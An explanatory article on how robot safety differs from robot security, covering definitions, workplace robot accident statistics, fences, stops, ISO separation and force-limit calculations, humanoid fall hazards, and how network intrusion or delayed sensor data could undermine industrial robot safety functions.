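# Robot safety and robot security: how they differ, how they connect, and what security robots do

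## What do robot safety and robot security mean?

Robot safety means protecting people and the things around them from harm caused by a robot, for example with a fence that keeps workers out of reach of a swinging arm. Robot security means protecting the robot's operation, data and controls from outside interference, for example with a password on the computer that steers the arm. Safety rules for robots grew out of factory accidents that go back to the 1970s, whereas most research on robot security dates from the last ten or fifteen years. Engineers still disagree about where safety ends and security begins.

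### From the fenced arm to the humanoid

The fenced factory arm, a jointed arm on a fixed base that welds, lifts or paints behind a barrier, is the oldest machine in this discussion. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) dates the first installation in a manufacturing plant to 1962. For decades, factories kept such arms safe by keeping people away from them. But in 1979, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, an arm fetching parts struck Robert Williams in the head and killed him while he was up in the shelving counting stock. The plant had no alarm and no fence around the arm, and the arm could not react to a person.

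Separation also helped security, more or less by accident. Matellán, Rodríguez-Lera and Balsa of the University of León point out that walls protected industrial robots physically and isolation protected them from hackers. Factories have since given up much of that isolation by connecting their robots to control networks, which raises output and cuts costs.

Newer machines also work without the fence. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm that shares a workspace with people, handing over parts or holding a workpiece steady. A mobile robot carries goods through factory or warehouse aisles that people also use. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person, with two arms and usually two legs, so that it can use spaces and tools designed for people. Each has a controller, a computer that drives the motors based on a program and sensor readings.

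Anyone who defines safety and security by what lies inside and outside the robot must first decide which parts belong to it. *RHM 0.4* (2022), a robot hacking manual by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, includes every component, whether or not it sits in the same housing, so the handheld panel an operator uses to program an arm is part of the robot. Without an agreed boundary, one engineer will count a faulty panel as a defect and another will count it as an outside disturbance.

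Research on protecting robots from outsiders came late. Mayoral-Vilches dates one of the first peer-reviewed papers on it to 2016, but a paper he wrote with Alzola Kirschgens and others cites an earlier study, from 2009. In that study, a University of Washington team tested three household robots and described how an intruder might use one to hurt its owner or damage the home.

### Hazard, threat and risk

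Safety engineers start from the hazard, a possible source of harm such as a moving arm or a hot tool. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes from ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery design, a chain that runs from the hazard, through a hazardous situation in which a person comes within its reach, to harm, which is injury or damage. A fence around a welding torch removes the hazardous situation, even though the torch is just as hot.

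*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) summarizes how ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, treats risk and safety. Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe, and safety is freedom from intolerable risk. A robot can therefore be safe even if it occasionally pinches a finger. A robot that has never hurt anyone may still be unsafe, if the only injury it could cause is a fractured skull and luck alone has prevented it so far.

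In a chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers start from the International Organization for Standardization's much wider definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, losing a day's production is a risk even if nobody is near the robot.

Security engineers, by contrast, start from the threat (a person or event that could exploit a weakness) and the vulnerability (the weakness itself). In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that a malicious actor can use directly to get into a system and make it operate in undesirable ways. For example, a maintenance login without a password is a vulnerability, and a dismissed technician who remembers the login is a threat.

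Risk is harder to estimate when it comes from a person acting deliberately. Hankin, in *The interaction between safety and security*, observes that safety specialists often work from actuarial tables, while security specialists more often look at threats to information. Brakes wear out at a measurable rate, but there is no comparable table for a dismissed technician, who may never try anything or may wait until nobody is watching. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) nevertheless treats a threat as one type of hazard, so that a single analysis can cover both attackers and worn brakes.

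### Direction or cause

Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues define safety as concerning the damage a robot may do in its environment, and security as ensuring that the environment "does not disturb the robot operation". Zhao finds the same distinction in the work of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who present it as the classic usage for critical systems of every sort. Hankin also prefers it, arguing that defining safety and security in terms of accidents and attackers leaves out essential aspects of both concepts.

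Within robotics, the wording has spread largely through Mayoral-Vilches, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, adopted the same definition in his manual and repeated it in his thesis. The 2018 paper lists every author's affiliation as Alias Robotics, a robot-security company. The definition may still be right, but these three uses of it are not independent endorsements.

People more commonly distinguish safety from security by cause, with safety covering accidents and malfunctions and security covering deliberate acts. Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson already used causation in 1992, in *On the Meaning of Safety and Security*. They called a system safety-critical if its failure could do people immediate, direct harm, and security-critical if its failure could help others to harm them. Their definition doesn't require those others to intend harm, but later work treats them as attackers. Mayoral-Vilches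 reports the traditional view among security specialists as "nothing bad happens naturally" for safety and "nothing bad happens intentionally" for security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise ties safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary.

Blokland and Reniers formalize the split by cause. They define safety as a condition in which negative effects on someone's objectives are unlikely, and security as a condition in which intentional negative effects are unlikely. Security is thus the part of safety that concerns intentional harm. They also draw each party's objectives as an arrow, and when two arrows point more than 90 degrees apart, one party's success damages the other's. This works as an illustration, but the angle between a factory's aims and a burglar's would be hard to measure.

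Many authors mix the two approaches, probably without noticing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, defines safety as limiting unacceptable physical risks and security as protecting against deliberate compromise. The first definition is based on outcome and the second on motive, so a hacked robot arm that hits someone falls under both. Bieder and Pettersen Gould list both distinctions in their introduction and mention authors who combine them on purpose. Combining them gives four kinds of event, which an imaginary factory can illustrate.

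| | Accident | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| Robot harms its surroundings | A worn brake lets a loaded arm sink onto a technician's hand. By direction: safety. By cause: safety. | A worker with a valid login and a grudge drives a mobile robot at a colleague. By direction: safety. By cause: security. |
| Surroundings disturb the robot | Low sun through a loading door blinds a mobile robot's camera, and the robot stops. By direction: security. By cause: safety. | An intruder locks the controller's files for ransom, and the line stands still. By direction: security. By cause: security. |

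*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) presents a forerunner of this grid. The name comes from its axes, system–environment and malicious–accidental. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet placed definitions used in three sectors (the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications) on these axes and found inconsistencies and overlaps, so robotics is not the only field with this problem. The framework also covers a system that harms itself, which in a factory might be an arm that drives its gripper into its own base.

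A single incident can involve both security and safety. If an intruder raises a cobot's speed limit, the surroundings have disturbed the robot, which is a security failure. It also becomes a safety failure if the arm then breaks an operator's wrist, because the robot has harmed its surroundings.

### Where the definitions part company

If direction separates safety from security, the stray light that blinded the camera is a security matter, because something outside the robot interfered with its operation. But passwords and software patches do nothing against the sun. A safety engineer can help by choosing a sensor that reports when it has lost its view and a controller that then stops the robot. Zhao's comparison of the two fields accordingly lists environmental disturbance among the sources of safety risk. If cause separates the fields instead, stray sunlight is a safety matter, but a teenager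 deliberately shining a bright lamp into the same camera is a security matter, even though the glare and the remedy are much the same.

The case of a worker who disables an interlock is harder to classify. An interlock is a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate in its fence, and a worker who has to clear a jam twenty times a shift may tape the switch down to avoid restarting the robot each time. By direction, this is a security failure because the worker interferes with the robot's controls, and it is also a safety failure if the arm then hits someone. By cause, the classification depends on whether the act or the harm must be deliberate, since the worker means to disable the switch but not to injure anyone. Blokland and Reniers require the negative effects to be intentional for a security failure, which points to safety here. Zhao lists foreseeable misuse under safety,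 and insiders and unauthorised access under security, so the case could fit either category.

Something like this happened in 1981, when a robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan killed Kenji Urada by pinning him against another machine. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues report that, according to factory officials, unhooking the wire fence would have shut off the robot's power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it, bypassing a protective device on purpose without meaning to harm anyone.

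A company can use the cause of an incident to decide whether to call the maintenance crew or the police, while a designer can use the direction of harm to decide whom or what to protect. For people who work within reach of a machine, direction seems the better starting point, because a broken wrist is the same injury whether a faulty brake or an intruder caused it. Sunlight is awkward to classify this way, but "robot safety" and "robot security" make most sense when defined by direction, with "accidental" or "deliberate" added where the cause matters.

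### Integrity, the property they share

Wherever the line runs, safety and security both depend on integrity, the property that nobody and nothing has wrongly altered a system's data, software or settings. Mayoral-Vilches builds his account of it largely on Bagnara (2017), in *MISRA C, for Security's Sake!*, a short essay on programming rules for cars and other machines with built-in computers. Bagnara gives two formulas from commonly used taxonomies:

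Safety = Integrity + Absence of catastrophic consequences

Security = Confidentiality + Integrity + Availability

The plus sign means "and". Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read information they have no right to see, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Integrity appears in both lines, and Bagnara describes it as the absence of improper alterations under normal and exceptional conditions. Its meaning differs only in the kind of exception considered, which is accidental for safety engineers and deliberate for security engineers.

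A cobot's settings might cap its speed at 250 millimetres a second while someone stands beside it. Whether a memory fault or an intruder changes that number to 1,500, the arm moves at the same speed and the operator has the same fraction of a second to get clear. Safety and security problems can also share an underlying defect. Bagnara's example is the buffer overflow, a programming error in which software writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. This error may cause a malfunction on an isolated machine, but an attacker can exploit it if the machine is connected.

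A robot can have integrity and still be unsafe, which is why the safety formula has another term. The arm that killed Robert Williams was doing its job of retrieving parts, and Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues mention no altered program or setting, but it had no way to take account of a man in its path. Security also covers breaches that need not physically harm anyone. A competitor who copies a welding program breaches confidentiality, but the robot keeps welding exactly as before.

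The thesis also covers quality, meaning that software runs according to its design and purpose. Quality overlaps with security, partly because engineers test for both with the same methods, but Mayoral-Vilches rejects the view that secure code is a subset of good code. He gives the example of a driverless factory cart. Its software may follow MISRA C, a strict set of programming rules for safety-critical systems, but if its communications channel has no encryption and no check on who is sending, an outsider can still read or change the messages.

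Mayoral-Vilches then draws safety as a large set that contains both security and quality, because he thinks a robot must have both before it can be safe. The formulas don't fully support this drawing, since confidentiality appears only in the security formula, for the reason shown by the copied welding program. They support only the narrower claim that a robot that has lost its integrity, whatever the cause, lacks something that safety requires. Whether security must always come first is a separate dispute.

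In the chapter *Integrity*, Peter Ladkin shows that engineering standards use the word "integrity" for three different kinds of thing. In IEC 62443, the standard for securing industrial control systems, it is a quality of the system. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, "safety integrity" is the probability that the system will perform its safety functions satisfactorily over a stated period. In the academic taxonomy from which Bagnara's wording comes, it is the absence of improper alterations. A safety engineer and a security engineer can therefore agree that a robot "has integrity" when one means a probability and the other means that nobody has improperly altered its program.

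Ladkin finds the narrow definition of integrity, that nothing has been improperly altered, too weak. His example is the "goto fail" bug, which came to light in February 2014 after reaching users' devices through an official Apple software update. The bug broke an essential function, but because the update was authorised, the system kept its integrity under that definition. He proposes two replacements. Functional integrity means that the behaviour a system needs to meet its requirements stays the same. Information integrity means that the system's information about the world is accurate.

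Information integrity is a particularly useful concept for robots because it covers cases like the camera in low sun. Nobody has altered the mobile robot's code or settings, but if the controller classifies the glare as an empty aisle, its information about the aisle is false. An attacker can also cause a mismatch between a robot's information and its surroundings. In their list of communication threats to remotely operated surgical robots, Matellán and colleagues separate changes to the surgeon's commands from changes to the video and touch signals sent back. If those returning signals are altered, a skilled and careful surgeon can cut in the wrong place even when the instruments carry out every command correctly.

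### One word for both, and a third use of "security"

Many languages have a single word that can mean either safety or security. Spiekermann lists *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. In Chinese, the word is *anquan*. Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and institutions, for security, without changing the official names of laws and standards.

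Zhao gives a practical reason, using a hypothetical carmaker that claims its self-driving system has a countermeasure for every hazard the company has identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. A reviewer who reads only of an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for evidence that the update check works. The example would apply to a robot with little change. Bieder and Pettersen Gould report that even with separate words for safety and security, many organisations hesitate over whether to run one department or two. They describe airports where safety staff and security screeners have different training and equipment.

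The English phrase "security robot" can be misleading. It means a robot that guards premises, usually by patrolling them and looking for anything out of the ordinary, whether or not the robot itself is well protected. Matellán and colleagues write that manufacturers first hardened defence and security robots, which face hostile attacks by definition. A patrol robot has a robot-safety problem if it rolls over a visitor's foot, and a robot-security problem if a stranger can watch through its cameras. It can have both problems and still guard the site well.

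## What keeps a robot from hurting the people who work beside it?

Robot arms mostly injure people by hitting them or by trapping them against something solid. A factory can keep people out of the arm's reach, or it can let them in and have the arm slow down, stop or press only gently. Both approaches work reasonably well for a machine bolted to the floor, but less well for a humanoid, which may fall on someone when its power goes off.

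### How people get hurt

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists the hazards of industrial robots in its *Technical Manual*. An arm can strike a worker or crush a hand or leg against another machine, and a mobile robot can drive into someone. A gripper may let go of a part in mid-swing, or a grinding wheel may break up and throw pieces. If a hydraulic line bursts, the arm may lose pressure and drop onto whoever is underneath. Small robots can be dangerous too, since an arm that can lift only three kilograms may still be holding a blade.

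Unexpected movement makes these hazards worse. A robot that is standing still may only be waiting for a signal, and OSHA notes that robot programs often contain movements that rarely occur. A worker who has watched an arm repeat one cycle all morning has little reason to expect a different one.

Robert Williams died when a robot's arm struck him at the Ford plant. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) dates his death to 25 January 1979, when the plant was having trouble with its automated inventory system. The arm kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Kenji Urada was crushed to death at the Kawasaki plant in 1981. In 1984 a robot's arm struck and killed a worker in the United States who had walked into an automated die-casting cell without switching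 off the power. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) presented that case as the country's first publicly documented robot death, although Williams had died five years earlier.

### What the counts show

Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), made the most careful count of robot-related deaths at work in the United States. The national register of fatal work injuries has no code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part. That left 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots accounted for 34 of them, and 32 of the 41 descriptions mentioned a robot that hit or caught the victim while moving under its own power.

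In 24 of the 41 cases, somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. Where the description named the job, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance came up in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but this rise may not be real. The register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011 on, so clerks were more likely to include details they had once left out.

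The total depends on what counts as a robot. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier figure from the same institute, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is twenty more than Layne's total, over a period two years shorter, presumably because the researchers defined robots differently. Layne's series is at least internally consistent and nearly flat, with seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same time, annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, though this compares American deaths with global installations.

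*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 nonfatal robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of these, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

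The largest set of cases comes from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) started with 2,399 insurance claims that matched their keywords, had three people read each one, and kept 1,076. Most were minor. In 85% of them, the worker missed no more than a week of work, and cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Six workers never returned to any kind of job, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

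Many of the Ohio claims had little to do with a moving robot arm. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting parts into a robot's station, and nearly a fifth involved an unpowered robot. Suresh and colleagues labelled three-quarters of the claims "collaborative" because the worker and robot shared a task such as welding or material handling, so the label does not mean that cobots in the narrow sense injured 815 people.

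Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers had no reliable figures for how many people worked near robots, so they could not calculate a rate. Most very large employers insure themselves, so they aren't in the data. The data also end in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks.

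### Fences, interlocks and stops

A fence protects people while they stay outside it, and an interlock stops the robot arm when someone opens the gate. Closing the gate should not restart the arm, because someone may still be inside, so the worker has to press a separate reset button outside the fence.

A fence can't protect workers during maintenance, because they have to go inside it. They are protected instead by lockout, in which the worker switches off the supply, padlocks the switch in that position and keeps the key. Anything that stores energy must also be made safe, such as a spring, a pressurised cylinder or an arm that could fall under gravity. Layne describes NIOSH investigations of accidents that happened without lockout. One worker had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine it served began its next cycle. Another was pulling debris from a driverless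 forklift when it started up again and crushed the worker.

Programmers can't always use lockout, because they often need to stand near the arm and watch it move. They steer it with a teach pendant, a portable control panel. The pendant normally has a switch that the programmer must hold in a middle position, so letting go or clenching in fright stops the robot. During this work, a monitoring function also keeps the arm below a set speed.

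A person triggers an emergency stop, normally with a red button, while the robot system triggers a protective stop itself, for instance when a light beam detects a leg in a restricted area. An emergency stop works only if somebody sees the danger in time and can reach the button, so it would not have helped Williams. Either kind of stop can cut the power immediately or bring the arm to a controlled stop first. In some protective stops, the motors stay on and a monitor checks that the arm does not move.

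No arm stops instantly, however. It takes time to react and more time to brake, and a person can walk some distance meanwhile.

### Keeping a distance

With speed and separation monitoring, a robot adjusts its speed to a person's distance instead of working behind a fence. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones around the robot. The arm runs at full speed while a person is in the green zone, slows when the person enters the yellow zone, and stops when they enter the red zone.

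The red zone must be large enough for the arm to come to rest before the person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots from 2016, contains a formula for this protective separation distance. In simplified form, it is:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

- S is the smallest distance allowed between the person and any dangerous moving part of the robot.
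- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. If nothing measures it, engineers use 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to brake.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot stands still.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot travels while braking.
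- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z is the uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

In this example, an arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. C and Z add up to 0.20 m.

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

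More than half of the required distance comes from the person's own walking. Every extra tenth of a second of sensor delay adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving until the robot reacts. A faster arm adds even more. If the same arm brakes equally hard from 2.0 m/s, it needs 0.6 s and 0.60 m to stop, and the required distance grows to 2.12 m.

A controller can also turn the calculation round and work out how fast the arm may move at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. If a is the robot's deceleration while braking, the limit is:

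v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(S − C − Z)) − a T_r − v_h

In the example, a is about 3.3 m/s². With the person 1.09 m away, the arm may move at 1.0 m/s, as before. At 0.80 m, it has to slow to 0.65 m/s, and at 0.36 m, it must stand still.

Published examples of the required separation distance vary a good deal. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small cobot moving at 0.5 m/s under a camera system. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for a larger cobot moving at 5 m/s. The second figure omits the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. It also uses a braking distance of 0.05 m, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in the stated 0.1 s travels 0.25 m. Correcting the braking distance alone raises the result to about 0.44 m. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gets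 a shorter distance by using half the robot's top speed to account for braking, although the arm has not begun to slow during the reaction time.

The 1.6 m/s figure is an assumption too, and someone who runs, or trips and falls towards the arm, closes the gap faster. The sensor also has to detect the right part of the body. Sanders and colleagues call for systems that can pick out individual hands and feet, which makes sense because many of the injured lost fingers.

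### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows contact to happen and keeps it gentle. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure, which depend on the part of the body. Engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. The energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, so the robot may move no faster than:

v_max = F_max / √(k m), where 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

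F_max is the largest force allowed on that body part, and k is its stiffness. The effective masses of the robot and the body part are m_r and m_h, meaning the mass that each contributes to the collision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker's hand can take 150 newtons, has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and has an effective mass of 1 kg, while the robot arm has an effective mass of 4 kg. The arm may then move at up to 0.75 m/s. If the hand is lying against a table, it can't recoil and behaves as though it were very heavy, so the limit drops to 0.34 m/s. A speed that is safe in open space may therefore be too high near a worktop or a wall.

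Limiting a robot's force isn't enough to make it safe. A push of 150 newtons is more dangerous from a sharp corner, which concentrates it on a small patch of skin, and a hot welding torch is unsafe to touch at any force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, therefore replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) points out. Swapping a rounded gripper for a knife creates a different application, even though the robot is the same.

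### How often a protection may fail

A robot's stops, monitors and force limits are safety functions, meaning that people are at greater risk if they fail. The machinery standard ISO 13849 grades the reliability of these functions in five performance levels, from a to e, with e the strictest. The grade depends largely on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to act when somebody needs it.

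Hartmann and colleagues report that most industrial robots need performance level d. Level b is enough if a robot's moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, it pushes with no more than 50 newtons, and it moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second. Level d permits at most one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, there would be about one every 114 years for a robot running day and night, or almost nine a year across a thousand such robots. Such a failure hurts someone only if they get in the robot's way before anyone finds the fault. Designers often build two separate channels, such as two contacts in one gate switch, so that a single broken part does not disable the stop.

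The grades suit parts that wear out or fail at random, but they are much less useful when every part works and the robot still does the wrong thing. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) see this as one of the main obstacles to certifying humanoids.

### Why a humanoid is harder

When something goes wrong with a fixed arm, the controller can lock the joints and switch off the power, and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot must constantly correct its balance to stay upright. Prather and Keller warn that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable, so locking a humanoid's joints and switching off its power to stop a dangerous movement may make it fall over.

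The fall itself can injure people. Current humanoids are on average 163 cm tall and weigh 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller. If the centre of mass of a robot that size drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 500 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the limit in the hand example corresponds to less than a quarter of a joule. A falling humanoid also reaches roughly as far as it is tall, so it could hit someone standing 1.09 m away, the distance in the earlier example.

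A humanoid can sometimes keep itself from falling by taking a step or swinging an arm. But safety standards commonly require that a stop create no new hazards, and that step may land on somebody's foot. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers can reduce the risk of falling and assess the remaining risk, but cannot eliminate it as they might with other hazards.

Performance levels fit this problem badly because they are based on how often components such as relays fail, and a humanoid may lose its balance on a wet ramp while every component is working. Prather and Keller think a success rate for each kind of behaviour would be more informative. They point to road vehicles, where a separate standard already covers systems that are unsafe even when nothing is broken. Nobody had published a standard test for balance by September 2025, although a five-year European project called EUROBench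 had developed several tests.

Research on humanoid safety isn't much further along. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from the previous five years and found that most dealt with physical safety, including ways to avoid collisions and cope with falls, while standards lagged behind the technology. The American injury statistics above can't show how often humanoids injure workers, because those series end between 2017 and 2022, before factories had many humanoids.

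Existing safety standards leave a gap for humanoid robots in industrial workplaces. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving about, and the one for personal-care robots does not apply in industry. The International Organization for Standardization is writing *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which had reached committee draft by June 2026. It covers robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that keep the public out. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, the work began in July 2025 and is due to take three years. Novanta is a supplier that sits on the working group, so it should know the timetable, but it also has an interest in the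 market the standard will open.

Manufacturers do not plan to wait until 2028. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility will ship Digit 5, a humanoid for use without a cage, in 2027. Digit 5 detects people with its own sensors, and a supervisor can also stop it with a handheld pendant from FORT Robotics. The pendant presumably has to bring the robot to a controlled halt, because cutting the power could topple it. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months. He also quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit stands to gain if robot makers agree, but Cass is right that people can learn little about rare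 events from a polished demonstration.

Prather and Keller want an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people. They would allow some use near humans before then, because engineers need that experience to write the standard. This seems defensible for a warehouse with trained staff and a marked-off area, but it is harder to defend for a home with a toddler, who can't be relied on to keep clear.

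### What depends on software and what does not

Some protections rely on weight, strength or distance, and work regardless of what the controller is doing. Others work only if the sensors are accurate, the software runs correctly and someone has entered the right settings. Most protections combine the two.

| Protection | What works by physics alone | What needs sensors, circuits, software or settings |
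|---|---|---|
| Fence with interlock | The barrier keeps people out. | A switch and a circuit must stop the robot when the gate opens. |
| Lockout | A padlocked switch keeps the power off. | Nothing, provided the worker also releases any stored energy. |
| Emergency stop | A wired button can break the power circuit directly. | A wireless pendant also needs a working radio link. |
| Protective stop | Brakes hold the arm once they engage. | A sensor must detect the problem, and a circuit or program must respond. |
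| Speed and separation monitoring | Only the brakes. | The system must locate the person and use correct speeds, times and distances. |
| Power and force limiting | A light arm, weak motors, padding and rounded edges soften the blow. | Speed and force limits must be correct for the task and the body part. |
| Humanoid balance | A wide base can keep a robot upright without power, if it has one. | On two legs, sensors and software must correct the balance continuously. |

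Robot makers have been moving protections from hardware into software. A traditional arm might have a steel stop that keeps it from turning too far, whereas a newer one may have a software limit that does the same job and that an engineer can change in minutes. This makes a robot much easier to adapt to a new task, but a wrong number can remove a protection without leaving any visible trace. According to Hartmann and colleagues, one safeguard under the new edition of ISO 10218 is a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings that changes if they do. A technician can compare it with the code on file, but a match does not prove that the original settings were right.

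Suppose the brakes on the arm from the earlier example wear until it needs 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop, but the controller is still set for 0.3 s and 0.15 m. The person now needs 1.51 m of clearance, but the controller still requires only 1.09 m. A fence that was far enough away to begin with would protect the person whatever the controller's settings.

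## How does interference with a robot become a danger to people?

Interference with a robot injures someone only if several things go wrong in sequence. An intruder must gain access to the robot and change a command, a setting or a sensor reading. The safety functions must then act on false information or fail to act, and a person must be within the robot's reach. Researchers have demonstrated every step short of injury, but there appears to be no public record of a deliberate attack on a workplace robot that hurt anyone.

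### Ways in

Most ways into a robot are connections that the factory set up for legitimate uses. Engineers program and monitor robots over a network, and manufacturers often add a remote link for maintenance. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) searched for about two weeks using search engines that index internet-connected devices and found 28 exposed factory robots. They did not try to connect to any of them for ethical reasons.

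The researchers also sent a survey to 50 robotics experts and got 20 replies. Five of the 18 who answered the question had robot controllers that were accessible from the internet, and 13 of 17 said that nobody had ever audited their computer systems. Nine of 17 did not consider an attack on a robot realistic. The sample is too small to represent the industry, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows that some professionals had not thought about the problem.

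A firewall keeps most outsiders away from a robot but does little about an intruder who is already inside the factory's network. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty told SecurityWeek, in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, that the networks cobots use are often flat, meaning nothing separates one group of machines from another. Dividing the network into zones can stop such an intruder. Switching off unused services and changing the default password also help.

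Some ways of interfering with a robot don't involve the factory network. A visiting contractor may be able to plug a device into the controller's service port, though a locked cabinet and an escort would make this harder. A software update can carry unwanted changes unless the robot checks the update's digital signature, a code that shows who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. Someone can also interfere with a camera by shining a lamp into it, without needing a login, but a second sensor of another kind, such as a pressure-sensitive mat, would still detect a person.

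### Changing a command, a setting or a reading

A false command makes the robot move when it shouldn't, and people nearby will probably notice. A false setting can go unnoticed for months. If an intruder raises a speed limit, for example, the robot may behave normally until a task calls for the higher speed. A false sensor reading gives the controller wrong information about the robot's surroundings, even though the program and settings are unchanged.

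Changing even one safety setting can invalidate a factory's safety work. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan et al., 2019) quotes a warning from the Danish cobot maker Universal Robots that if any safety parameter changes, "the complete robot system shall be considered new". The factory then has to repeat the approval process, including the risk assessment. If someone changed a parameter secretly, the factory would be running the robot with settings that nobody had assessed, and its paperwork would describe the old ones.

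Access rights can keep interference from endangering people, for instance by letting an operator start a program but not edit the safety settings. Quarta and colleagues also suggest a confirmation switch wired directly to the controller. A remote intruder who has taken over the pendant's screen can fake a tap on it but can't press a physical switch.

### Half a second of delay

A safety function can fail by not acting, or by acting correctly on wrong information. The earlier separation example shows that a small error can be enough. The arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and takes another 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. It needs 1.09 m of clearance, which includes 0.20 m for reach and uncertainty.

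Now suppose that interference delays the detection of a person by 0.5 s and the controller treats the late readings as current. The real reaction time is 0.6 s, and the distance needed is:

S = 1.6 × (0.6 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.44 + 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 2.39 m

The controller still enforces a gap of 1.09 m between the person and the arm, which is 1.30 m too little. They approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so they can close that gap in 0.42 s. The arm doesn't begin to brake until 0.6 s have passed, so in the worst case it hits the person at full speed.

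Slowing the arm would reduce the force of a collision, but 1.09 m would still be too short a distance. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in the 0.6 s before the arm responds. Adding the 0.20 m for reach and uncertainty brings the required distance to 1.16 m, even if the arm is barely moving.

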